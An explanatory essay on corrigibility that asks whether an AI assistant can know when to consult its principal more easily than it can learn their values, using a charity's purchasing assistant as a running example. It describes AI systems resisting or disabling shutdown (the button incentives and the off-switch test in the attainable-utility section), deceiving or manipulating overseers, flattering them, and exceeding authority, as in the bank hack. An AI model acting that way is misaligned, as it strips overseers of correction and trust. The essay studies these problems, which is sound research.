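# Is it easier to know what a principal wants to be consulted about than to know their values?

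## What is being compared, and in what sense could one be easier?

In AI safety research, an AI assistant's *principal* is the person it works for, who may correct it, retrain it or switch it off. No principal can write down everything they care about, so an assistant with any freedom of action will eventually face a choice that its instructions don't settle. Designers can prepare it by teaching it the principal's values well enough that it chooses as the principal would have. Or they can try to make it recognise the choices that the principal would want to make in person, and refer those to the principal. If an assistant needs to know much less to recognise those choices than to learn the principal's values, it could be safe to use long before it understood its principal well.

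Suppose a small charity runs a food bank and a night shelter. Its director has given an AI assistant a bank card and an email account to handle the purchasing. On most days the assistant reorders tinned food, nappies and printer paper. Then a supplier offers 20% off in return for a three-year contract. The van fails its inspection, and the repair would cost nearly as much as a used replacement. A local company offers free refrigerators if its logo can go on the shelter door. In each case the assistant can act at once or write to the director first.

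### Sorting actions and ranking outcomes

Knowing when to consult the director means being able to tell, for any proposed action, whether she would want to be asked first. Each action gets one of two labels, "ask" or "do not ask". Knowing her values means being able to rank outcomes as she would, such as whether she would prefer a newer van or a part-time caseworker, or full refrigerators with a logo on the door or half as much food and no logo. The ranking has to cover outcomes she has never considered, such as a merger that would feed twice as many people but close the shelter.

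That is a demanding standard, and there are weaker ones. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, their revealed preferences (what their past choices show), their ideal preferences, their interests or their values. The director may have told the assistant to buy the cheapest bread and yet have paid extra to the same baker for ten years, so instructions and revealed preferences can differ even on a small purchase. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests a demanding definition of value, under which an outcome is valuable to the extent that the person would judge it so after extensive deliberation.

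A temporary bookkeeper in her first week may know what the director wants to be consulted about while knowing hardly anything about the director's values. She knows to ask about the contract, the van and the refrigerators, but she can't predict what the director will decide on any of them. The reverse case is less familiar. Suppose the assistant has studied ten years of the director's decisions, correctly predicts that she would refuse the logo, and refuses it on her behalf. She is dismayed, because the company's owner sits on her board and she had wanted to make that decision herself. The assistant ranked the results as she does, but it wrongly classed the refusal as something it could do without asking her.

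The example depends on what counts as an outcome. If "the director refused, after a phone call" and "the assistant refused" are different outcomes, then anyone who knows her complete ranking of outcomes also knows when she wants to be consulted. In this broad sense, fully knowing her values includes knowing when to consult her. The bookkeeper case shows that someone can know when to consult a person without fully knowing that person's values. It is still unclear how much of the ranking an assistant needs before its labels are good. Critics of the consulting approach think it needs most of it.

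Knowing what a principal wants to be consulted about is also different from consulting them. An assistant may correctly predict that the director would want to be asked before it buys the van, and buy it anyway.

### Corrigibility, narrow and wide

The missing disposition is usually called *corrigibility*. A principal needs it because any goal given to a machine may need changing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three ways this happens: the developers specified the goal wrongly, the system generalised wrongly from its training once conditions changed, or the developers' preferences changed. For the charity, "lowest price per meal" may have been a poor goal from the start, the assistant may have learned from winter orders and still be buying heating fuel in July, or the director may have decided that the food bank should offer more fresh food.

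*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave the term its first technical treatment. It defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its creators intervene to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. An agent that maximises a score will usually score lower by that measure if its goal is changed. For example, an assistant that scores itself on cheap meals expects fewer of them once the director has switched its goal to fresh food. Even if it learns that she never wanted cheap meals, its score gives it no reason to allow the switch.

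Their definition sets at least four conditions:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the breakage. If the spending limit on the charity's card stops working, the assistant tells the director.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. If it sets up a second program to handle deliveries, the director can stop that one too.

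The formal part of the paper covers only a shutdown button, and even that problem is hard to solve cleanly. Suppose the assistant expects a score of 100 if it carries on and receives 40 for shutting down when the director presses the button. If the chance of a press is one in two, it expects 70. If it can lower that chance to one in ten by persuading her not to press, it expects 94, so it has a motive to persuade her. If the shutdown reward is 160 instead, it has a motive to provoke her into pressing. These motives disappear only when the two amounts are equal. Soares and colleagues could make them equal in a simple model, but they found no proposal that met all their requirements. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, published ten years later, there had still been little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

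Researchers differ on how active a corrigible system should be. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Corrigibility* (2025) describes a passive form, in which the agent does not interfere with correction, and a stronger form, in which it would rebuild a broken shutdown button. The entry leaves the stronger form out of the basic specification because people may prefer a machine that does not concern itself with its own shutdown.

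Christiano uses "corrigibility" to cover much more than shutdown buttons. In an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) wants AI systems to help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, stay informed and avoid unpleasant surprises, make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and acquire resources and keep effective control of them. He also wants the systems to help ensure that all this continues. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, summarizes the idea as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control.

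In both senses, the agent is disposed to accept and assist correction by the principal, and to leave the principal able to correct it. The wider sense requires the agent to know more about the principal. A machine can stop when someone presses a button without knowing anything about that person, but to spare the director unpleasant surprises, it has to predict what would surprise her. Consulting belongs mostly to the wider sense, which is why it matters what the agent knows about the principal.

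### Agents that choose act by act

Christiano's account relies on an *act-based agent*, which chooses each action by the principal's preferences about that action and pursues no long-term goal of its own. His essay *Act based agents* groups three kinds of learning system under the name. He writes that such an agent considers "our short-term preferences", which include the preference that it be corrigible. An act-based agent turns off because the principal prefers it to, which Christiano contrasts with the balancing of rewards in the button model. Whether "prefers" refers to what the principal says today or to what she would say after long thought is a separate difficulty.

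An *approval-directed* agent takes the action that the principal would rate most highly. *Approval directed agents*, also by Christiano, describes such an agent, Arthur, and his human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating *r*(*a*) that Hugh would give each available action *a* if Hugh considered it at length. He then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[*r*(*a*)], where E is the average over Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's rating. Arthur works from predictions, so Hugh need not actually rate anything.

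For the charity's assistant, "write to the director first" is one more action with a predicted rating. An approval-directed assistant therefore needs no separate rule for consulting, because it asks when it predicts that asking would score highest. When it asks thus depends heavily on how the director would rate its actions. Christiano imagines Arthur in front of a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapse, and Arthur believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the rest, Arthur drives across, because crossing is very probably best. Hugh can prevent this by marking down risky behaviour as such, or by giving a disastrous crossing a very bad rating and excessive caution only a small penalty. Christiano adds that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur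 already knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when he only believes he knows it.

An *imitation learner* takes the action that the principal would tell it to take. It can therefore consult the director when it predicts that she would tell it to "check with me". If it only copied her own conduct, it would never write to her, because she does not write to herself.

A *narrow value learner* learns the principal's immediate, practical preferences, such as stocked shelves, invoices paid on time, and no calls from the bank. An ambitious value learner would try to learn what she ultimately wants these things for. Christiano illustrates the range with a chess player choosing a move, who may want to castle, keep the bishop, win the game, gain the respect that winning brings, and have a fulfilling life. He admits in *Act based agents* that he does not know exactly where "narrow" ends.

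All three designs are limited to the principal's foresight, though the principal may get help from other AI systems. Interest in them has outlasted Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), the training scheme that Christiano built around them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, restates the idea as AI that would not lie to its supervisors because the supervisors would not want it to, and warns that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

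### Four meanings of "easier"

The comparison between knowing what a principal wants to be consulted about and knowing their values developed across several exchanges from 2015 to 2021, and no single author proposed it as a thesis. The exchanges were the workshop paper on shutdown, Christiano's essays and the comments under them, a long series of questions and replies in 2018, and a 2021 argument over whether an AI can be safe without having learned human values. The participants variously wrote "simple", "easy to learn" and "robust", and "easier" can refer to any of at least four claims.

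A rule for when to consult a principal may be easier to know than the principal's values because it is shorter when stated in full. Theorists measure this length by the shortest computer program that carries out the rule. For ten possible purchases, a list of ask-or-not labels takes ten bits, while a complete ranking takes about 22, since ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. But the list covers only those ten purchases. The relevant length is that of a rule that can also label unlisted purchases, and such a rule might contain a good part of the ranking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, suspects that corrigibility has a "simple core". The wiki entry roughly describes this core as an agent's understanding that it is flawed, that its ways of checking itself may be flawed too, and that it should let a less flawed outsider correct it.

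Short rules are not always quick to learn. The four-digit code for the shelter's alarm is short, but it can't be worked out by studying other alarm codes. The director learned to recognise her treasurer's voice after two phone calls, though she could never write down how she does it. Machine learning researchers therefore also measure difficulty by the number of examples needed. By that measure, the comparison is between how many past purchases the director must mark "fine" or "you should have asked" before the assistant labels new ones reliably, and how many pairs of outcomes she must compare before it ranks new outcomes as she would. *Approval directed agents* describes a small case from Christiano's own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some examples and trained a model to predict his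 choice. The model could then have decided when to use each method and when to ask him for more data.

"Easier" could also mean more tolerant of error. An assistant that asks about five purchases too many each month is a nuisance, but one that slightly misjudges how the director weighs food against shelter beds, and commits the year's budget accordingly, may do lasting damage. So may an assistant that consults the director about everything it should except three-year contracts. In *Act based agents*, Christiano suggests that a wide range of readings of a person's preferences around the right one are good enough. He also makes the stronger claim that agents within such a range tend to move towards its centre, which he calls a "broad basin of attraction". *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, lists the simple core and the robustness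 as separate intuitions, and a reader could accept either one alone.

Finally, a disposition that is short to state, quick to teach and tolerant of errors in one system can still disappear in a more capable one. Yudkowsky's doubts are strongest here. He calls deference "anti-natural", meaning that most ways of reasoning well tend to remove it. Christiano quotes Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle.

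People who disagree about the comparison often mean different things by it. Yudkowsky grants that the core of corrigibility is probably simpler than the whole of human value, but doubts that training on labelled examples would find it or that it would last. Christiano takes this "simple core" to correspond to his own view that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn, but he does not expect anyone to specify it in a simple form that a programmer could use. Yudkowsky would not rely on corrigibility unless people could formalise it and check it themselves. Christiano thinks this is unnecessary, and gives about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can articulate in advance and that will matter in analysing AI systems.

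## Why might a shallow understanding of the principal be enough?

Christiano gives his reasons in a few paragraphs of his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, where he considers an agent that is ignorant of the principal's preferences or mistaken about them. His argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses among actions by predicting how the principal would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?"
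2. A crude model of people is enough to predict that the principal would object to being deceived, overridden or harmed.
3. Recognising that a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising the plan.
4. Agents predict the principal better as they become more capable.

If all four are true, an assistant can avoid taking control away from its principal long before it can rank outcomes as the principal would. The food bank's assistant may have no idea whether the director would rather have a newer van or a part-time caseworker, but it can predict that she would be furious to learn it had hidden the van's failed inspection from her.

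### Judging actions one at a time

If an act-based assistant chooses by predicted approval but accepts correction less readily than the director would like, it has misjudged one of her preferences. Christiano uses this to answer Steve Omohundro, a researcher who argued that almost all AI systems would protect their goals from modification. The director has a view about whether her assistant should protect its goals, and an act-based agent weighs that view along with her other preferences.

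Christiano contrasts this with an assistant that shares the director's long-term aims and accepts correction only because it usually serves those aims. If the assistant gets her aims slightly wrong, it will eventually expect one of her corrections to do harm by its own standard, which will give it a reason to resist her. He sees the same weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine infers a goal it is supposed to share from a person's behaviour. An act-based assistant could make the same small error about food and shelter beds and still predict that the director wants to be able to cancel its orders.

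Careless supervision should also do limited damage. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an apathetic Hugh who rates Arthur's proposed actions only superficially. Arthur would then work half-heartedly, but he would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice the problem unless he had approved of actions that concealed it.

All of this assumes that developers can build an agent that really chooses this way. Christiano grants that they might not get one by searching for the system that earns the best ratings in tests. That system might not seek approval outside the tests, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably try to have as many children as possible. He is also unsure whether an intelligent agent can do without internal goals. Arthur might run a calculation because it helps him predict Hugh's ratings,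 and that is already a small goal. Christiano proposes that Arthur choose these internal steps by Hugh's predicted approval too.

Christiano gave examples of how those steps can go wrong in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai's 2018 critique. An agent that looks for the fastest way to make someone toast, and checks for drawbacks only afterwards, has already searched for something the person may not want. It should weigh the drawbacks while it devises the method. If its plan includes a step such as making sure that a meddlesome human can't stop it, it should recognise that step as bad. Christiano also distinguishes asking what would be best according to an estimate of the person's values from asking what to do *given that* the estimate is only a best guess. An agent that asks only the first question has no reason to find out more, so a shallow understanding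 is safe only if the agent takes into account that it is shallow. For example, an assistant that estimates that the director slightly prefers used vans, and treats the matter as settled, will buy one without writing to her.

### Whose standard of "easy"?

In Christiano's most extreme example of a predictable objection, from *Act based agents*, an agent needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. It can also guess that the user would not do the killing, and that the killing would not serve the user's practical aims. *Corrigibility* extends the claim to milder cases: people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, and they don't want it to lie to them.

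Yudkowsky objected that this is a very anthropocentric judgment of what is easy. People find it obvious that others dislike being lied to because they are people themselves and have spent their lives among people. A machine with quite different concepts might need a long list of cases and exceptions to represent "being misled". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth's best guess is that such objections come from Yudkowsky expecting AI systems to use internal concepts fundamentally alien to human ones, at least in the places that matter.

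Christiano replies that he thinks it is fairly easy to predict from a description of a plan whether someone is being misled, compared with the difficulty of producing a strategically deceptive plan. Whatever concepts a machine uses, if they are good enough for it to produce such a plan, they should be good enough for it to recognize that the plan misleads someone. He adds that developers will have a great deal of evidence about this long before any system is superintelligent.

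The comparison answers Yudkowsky's charge where deception is involved. It helps less with objections that don't involve deception, because in those cases the machine hasn't done a harder task that would guarantee it can do the easier one. For those objections, Christiano relies on the evidence he expects from ordinary machine learning. Language models trained on human writing have since made it much more plausible that a machine can learn human categories, though they don't show which categories a very different or much more capable system would use.

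Steven Byrnes doubts that notions such as manipulation would still make sense given a better understanding of people. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he accepts that these notions are simple for humans, but he thinks they depend on a false picture of free will as a cause that itself has no cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. In reality, everyone's desires have earlier causes, and even true information can change what a person wants. Byrnes argues that the better an AI models someone, the less sense it makes to separate that person's own choices from the ones that others have induced. If he is right, an AI with a crude model of the director could easily see her objection, while one with a very good model might find it harder to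 say what she is objecting to.

Christiano's agent could work without settling this question. An astronomer can predict when a friend will say that the sun has gone down, without believing that the sun moves. Similarly, an assistant can predict that the director would feel manipulated without sharing her theory of the will. Byrnes considers an AI that relies on human judgment in this way. He worries that the judgment can shift over time, and that an AI with its own aims for the world might contribute to the shift.

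### From deception to ordinary decisions

A plan to deceive someone usually contains evidence that they would object. Suppose the assistant considers telling the director that the van passed its inspection, because otherwise she would cancel the week's deliveries. The lie is useful only if she would act differently if she knew the truth. An assistant that understands this needs to know little more to predict that she would object. Christiano makes the same point about an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. It keeps the plot secret because it knows that people don't want to die.

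He concedes in the 2018 discussion that this depends on what an AI can notice. An AI that can devise a plan that earns a high reward by killing someone can probably notice the killing. It must also understand that killing is bad, or at least risky enough to check with a human first, and it must understand a person who tells it that something is bad. He thinks developers could probably verify some of these assumptions by experiment. But he expects them to fail in some situations, because a plan may look good and give no sign of why it is dangerous.

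Most decisions that a principal would like to hear about involve no deception. In Dai's example, he asks an AI to make some money and it hacks into his bank undetected, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano does not count this as incorrigible, though it would be if the AI had avoided detection because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. He considers an AI that acts out of ignorance incompetent, and he thinks a competent agent would probably avoid this particular mistake.

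The three-year supply contract is the same type of mistake. The assistant signs it without hiding anything or expecting an objection. Its plan contains no clue that it should have asked, so it doesn't help that deception is relatively easy to spot.

A commenter in the same discussion, zhukeepa, proposed calling an assistant "high-impact calibrated" if, whenever its principal would consider an action high-impact, it classifies the action correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. Even a small ε makes a miss likely over enough decisions. If ε is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of catching all of twenty such decisions in a year is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and for two hundred decisions it is about 13%. zhukeepa thought that an AI without this ability would be unsafe even if it were corrigible, and that to acquire it the AI would have to share much of the principal's way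 of seeing things. One of zhukeepa's comparisons was to a company founder who hires a chief executive with plenty of business experience but the wrong taste.

Christiano replied that an AI can mostly recognise high-stakes decisions by simple signs, such as whether they are irreversible and how many resources they use up. Noticing that an agreement binding all of one's future behaviour is important takes little philosophical skill, even if knowing which agreements are good would take extraordinary sophistication. This is probably the best short argument that knowing when to consult is easier than knowing values. It works for the supply contract, which lasts three years, and the van, which costs a large part of the budget.

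It does not work for the refrigerators, because they are free and anyone with a screwdriver can take the logo off the shelter door. The offer matters to the director because of who sits on her board. The assistant could learn another sign, such as any public association with a business, but to choose the right signs it has to know something about what charities care about, and perhaps about this director. Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah, two other alignment researchers, later disagreed about how much of a person's values an assistant must know to do such sorting.

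Christiano could accept an assistant that sometimes misses things its principal cares about. He told zhukeepa that he sees subtle but catastrophic errors by a well-meaning AI as quite rare, and much less of a problem than an AI working against people. Neither gave figures, and how rare such errors are probably depends on how much freedom the assistant has.

### Better prediction and unfamiliar situations

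Christiano thinks an agent becomes less likely to fail at predicting its principal as it gets smarter. If developers soon build systems that predict well enough to be corrigible, he expects their superintelligent successors to do so too. This is his answer to the fear that systems will stop deferring as they become more capable.

However, an assistant that is better at predicting what would upset the director can use that ability to avoid those actions or to hide them from her more effectively. Byrnes gives a reason to expect more effective hiding in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He thinks a system that learns from people's approval will learn "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty, since people react at once to how the system comes across. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does, and this is his expectation,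 not an experimental result. His doubt is more about whether training would produce the agent that Christiano describes than about whether that agent would predict well.

Christiano restricts the argument to the *training distribution*, meaning situations like those in which the agent learned. He sets aside whether the agent's predictions stay reliable in other situations, a problem he says any approach that uses machine learning will face. He grants that an agent's learned corrigibility is not adequate protection against this problem, and names adversarial training as the most plausible solution. In adversarial training, developers search for cases in which a system fails and then train it on them. For example, they might invent hundreds of tempting offers to small charities until they found some that the assistant wrongly accepted without asking.

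This is a large exception, because a more capable agent also has more unusual actions to choose from. An assistant trained on thousands of routine purchases may do well until a supporter leaves the charity a block of tenanted flats and the assistant finds a way to borrow against the rent. Its predictions have to improve faster than its options become unusual. In 2018 Christiano wrote that AI safety shouldn't rest on detailed claims about how a system will behave in new conditions, though he hoped it could still avoid deliberate wrongs there. An assistant that avoids deliberate wrongs wouldn't lie to the director about the flats, but it might not realise that she wants to hear about the loan.

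### An overseer who takes everything literally

Dai's main objection is about how the agent would learn to defer. In IDA, people split a hard task into smaller ones for copies of the current model to work on, and developers then train a new model to reproduce the combined result. Christiano wanted to keep the pieces small, partly for security, since a long and strange input might mislead or manipulate the person reading it. He accepted that this would replace the human overseer with an "impoverished" one who could respond only to the billion most common queries.

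Dai thinks this would lose much of what makes people good at deferring. He compares it with translation. A skilled translator knows more about both languages than she could write down, but most of that knowledge is useless if she sees only a few words at a time, without their context. When Dai tries to be corrigible, he builds a model of the other person from everything he knows about them and about people generally, and uses it to work out what a request means. He then looks for a course of action that balances fulfilling the request, respecting the person's morals and, most importantly, keeping them in control. He can't fully explain how he does any of this, so he doubts that anyone could teach it in fragments.

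He argues that the overseer would then take requests too literally without knowing it. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has two meanings. Suppose the director writes "order the usual for Christmas". She may mean the usual weekly delivery or the hampers that the food bank gave out last December. An assistant that sees only the first meaning has no reason to ask her which she meant, however willing it is to be corrected.

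Dai tested the point with a sentence about "some of the undisciplined children in his class" who couldn't sit still. It can mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined children generally were. Christiano sketched how a team working on small pieces might interpret it. The team would divide the sentence, list the possible meanings of each part and judge which combinations were plausible. Christiano wasn't sure this would find the second meaning without a very large search through a database of language or a deliberate search for nearby meanings.

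Another commenter, William, suggested preparing the overseers with training in AI safety and a manual on how small queries can mislead. Dai replied that if the instructions were good enough to catch ambiguities reliably, the overseers would be following them so mechanically that programmers might as well write the program directly. The AI could instead learn about people from outside sources, but Dai thinks that brings back the original choice between large pieces of interaction, which might corrupt the people it learns from, and small ones, which would leave out what it needs.

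Christiano called this a reasonable but not decisive objection. He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped for a core that never works against its user as it grows, and that gets better at other things, including modelling the user and noticing ambiguity. He had used "corrigible" to mean an AI that helps its user as well as it can, whatever its level of ability. He also doubted that a system with a poor model of its user would be much more dangerous than a typical human assistant, because modelling the user well is only one of many things that affect safety. Dai accepted that he had misunderstood how Christiano used the word, but he still expected such an AI either to refuse most requests or to make many more mistakes than a person would.

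The reply saves corrigibility by treating the ability to notice ambiguity as part of general competence instead. This concedes a lot in the comparison between knowing when to consult a principal and knowing their values. A shallow understanding may be enough for an assistant not to deceive or override its principal, but to know when to consult, it must also notice that there is something to ask. Christiano expects that ability to come later, and his argument does not show that it requires only a shallow understanding.

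### Approval without IDA

Byrnes returned to approval-directed agents in March 2026 with *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. He rejects IDA and expects none of its algorithms to work very well, but he keeps the idea that the principal's present judgment should decide which plans an AI carries out. He explains it with a comparison that the researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that tries to get a high future rating from a person has a reason to manipulate that person. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by the person's current judgment, a plan to brainwash them scores badly, because they would hate it now.

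A real supervisor could not inspect all those plans. Byrnes notes that a human considers several plans a second while going about the day, and a useful AI would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Developers would therefore have to put a learned imitation of the supervisor inside the AI, and Byrnes does not know what would happen when the imitation differed from the real person. Christiano set this reliability problem aside, but it is central to this design.

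The design also limits what the AI can do. An AI asked to invent new nanotechnology might consider an experiment that its supervisor has never heard of and could not understand, and an imitation of the supervisor would not know how to rate it. Christiano had accepted that his agents would be limited in this way, but in *Act based agents* he argued that the user need only be within "striking distance" of the AI, and might take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. An assistant could explain an incomprehensible plan and ask about it. The director can spend a few days on the van, but she can't spend that long on each of a thousand decisions a month.

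Byrnes's evidence that the approach might work at all comes from human pride. He imagines Alex, who greatly admires an honest man called Hugh. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would impress Hugh later, but when Alex considers it now, he imagines Hugh being appalled, which makes the plan less appealing. Byrnes attributes this effect to an innate human drive he calls "Approval Reward". He admits that Alex might go ahead anyway if other motives outweighed this drive, and he does not know whether the analogy leads to a safe AI.

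A commenter on the post questioned whether humans show that an agent can seek approval without becoming less capable. The commenter suggested that the smartest people may go into mathematics because others can check their results, and avoid philosophy and long-term strategy because others can't. If so, the need for approval holds humans back too. Byrnes answered that he was claiming only that a physicist may take pride in qualities that Jesus or a cartoon character would admire, and that neither has to understand string theory to admire them. The commenter then asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning AI and was only trying to understand a motive that some people sometimes have.

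Another commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor could follow. New concepts build on older ones, so a supervisor might understand an unfamiliar experiment if the AI explained it in stages, and could reject it if the explanation was nonsense. This would recover some of the lost capability but would require more work on each unfamiliar idea.

By July, Byrnes had become more pessimistic. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he judges that an AI with Christiano's kind of corrigibility would be worse and harder to achieve than one that wants to find out the truth and tell people about it. He expects an AI that wants immediate approval to flatter people, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them. He thinks even an AI that took pride in being helpful would flatter people, because most of them don't find it helpful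 when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. Such an assistant might know that the director ought to hear about the van but put off telling her because she has had a bad week.

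## Does telling which decisions are important already require the principal's values?

Christiano expects an assistant to recognise important decisions by simple signs, such as how much they cost and whether anyone can reverse them. In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, drawing on discussions with Rebecca Gorman, argued that such signs are unreliable unless they rest on human values. Any AI acting in the world affects it, and a safe one must avoid large or dangerous effects. Armstrong holds that human values define which effects are large or dangerous.

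He imagines a very powerful AI whose work has left the Earth slightly unbalanced, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the AI measures effects by the mass they displace, the change in the orbits counts as huge and the death of every human as trivial, so it might kill everyone to correct the balance. People are indifferent to many physically large effects, such as storms forming in slightly different places, but care intensely about some tiny ones, such as a change to the number in their bank account.

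One commenter thought people seem indifferent to the weather only because they can't control it. If they could steer a hurricane away from a city, they would care a lot. A person who switches on a fan to blow an apple off a table doesn't need to think about hurricanes, but an AI that could foresee the fan causing one would have to. Armstrong agreed, though he thought people would hardly mind if the same weather came six days early.

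The food bank's assistant has this problem on a smaller scale. When it orders forty loaves, it sends a van across town, gives business to one baker instead of another and changes who stands next to whom in the queue. It has to ignore nearly all of these effects, and it can't ask the director about each one to find out which to ignore.

### Signs that mention no values

If Armstrong is right, any rule for spotting important decisions that makes no reference to values will sometimes ask about trifles and sometimes miss what matters. Four common candidates fail both ways at the food bank:

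| The assistant asks before an action that… | A needless question | A wrong silence |
|---|---|---|
| it can't undo | It asks before emailing a receipt, because it can't unsend the email. | It opens the shelter two hours late one January night. It can restore the timetable in a second, so it doesn't ask. |
| has large side effects | It asks about the monthly delivery of four tonnes of tins, which fills the storeroom. | It replaces one brand of biscuit with a similar one that contains nuts. |
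| is new to it | It asks because the usual printer paper now comes in packs of four. | It sends the usual yearly appeal to a supporter who died last week. |
| reduces the director's options | It asks before letting a free trial lapse on software that nobody uses. | It arranges a credit line, which adds to her options. She has promised the trustees never to borrow. |

Developers already use irreversibility to decide when an AI agent should stop and ask. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so the system leaves the decision about whether to ask to a language model, which has learned a good deal from human writing about what people mind. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions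 into five classes by how they could be recovered from, and by default has the agent ask before taking any action in the upper three. It presents reversibility as an addition to judgments of severity and authorisation.

Even whether an action can be undone depends on what people care about. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, describes a robot whose fastest route involves kicking a bucket of water into a shallow pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people just want a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket afterwards. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, nobody can restore it. Almost any action does irreparable harm by some conceivable standard, so a robot that avoided all such actions would never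 move.

Armstrong made a more extreme version of the argument in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, also from 2019. He imagines developers announcing a "low-impact" AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the developers can't remember which. A war is obviously the larger impact, but someone could write a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) that penalizes a yellow light in that room at that hour so heavily that the war counts as the cautious choice. To rule that function out, the developers must say something about what people reasonably want. A commenter objected that an AI that divides the world into natural categories probably wouldn't take such a function seriously. The commenter thought informal reasoning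 could justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure was below one in a billion.

### Protecting options without knowing what they are for

A more mathematical attempt comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their agent has a main task and a set of extra goals, which the designers can generate at random. Before it acts, it estimates how well it could pursue each extra goal after the action, and how well it could pursue that goal if it did nothing for one step. It then adds up the differences:

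PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*s* is the present situation, *a* is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and *Q*ᵢ is the score the agent could expect on extra goal *i*. The agent divides this penalty by the total score it could expect if it did nothing, multiplies the result by λ, which sets how cautious it is, and subtracts that from its reward for the main task. Suppose it could score 10, 20 and 30 on three extra goals if it did nothing, and 10, 8 and 33 if it acted. The scores differ by 0, 12 and 3, so the penalty is 15, which is 0.25 when divided by the total of 60. With λ at the paper's default of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.17 from its reward.

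Random goals can help because goals overlap. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, including one the designers forgot to mention. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, even though nobody had told the agent what a side effect was. This result is good evidence that an agent can preserve some of what people want without knowing what they want.

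One version failed a test by disabling its off switch when it should have let itself be shut down. The penalty compared each action with waiting for a single step. An agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately and waiting looked almost equally good for the agent's other goals. The paper suggests comparing the consequences several steps ahead.

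The food bank's assistant could use the same penalty to decide when to ask, writing to the director whenever the penalty passed some limit. But the penalty measures how much an action changes what the *agent* can achieve. It counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that escapes shutdown also gains. The assistant would therefore ask whether to bank a large donation, since the money would make it better at almost any goal. It would not ask before printing the name of a donor who had asked to stay anonymous, because the newsletter hardly changes what the assistant can do next and the penalty would be close to zero.

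Alexander Turner, the method's lead author, told Armstrong that the bucket was the wrong test, because the method is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want, and not to work out which changes matter to them. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested that the penalty might treat the buckets differently. For most goals, kicking one over loses roughly the resources needed to mix the same water again, so the agent would take more care with an expensive mixture. That could protect the factory's bucket but not the bathwater, whose owner wants those particular molecules, because most random goals don't depend on them.

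Victoria Krakovna, who also studies side effects, thought this was the core of Armstrong's objection. A measure that uses no information about preferences may give the same penalty whether or not the water has sentimental value. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she said it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that was both useful and independent of values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. Shah had argued that such a measure must also prevent every catastrophe and let the AI do useful work, and that these requirements conflict. If people had cared above all about remaining the best players of board games, a program that beat the champions at Go would have been a catastrophe. A penalty large enough to forbid every action would prevent that catastrophe, but it would also prevent any useful work.

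Impact measures also have a practical limit. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that they generally need to observe the full state of the environment, which is possible in a grid world but infeasible for an agent with an email account.

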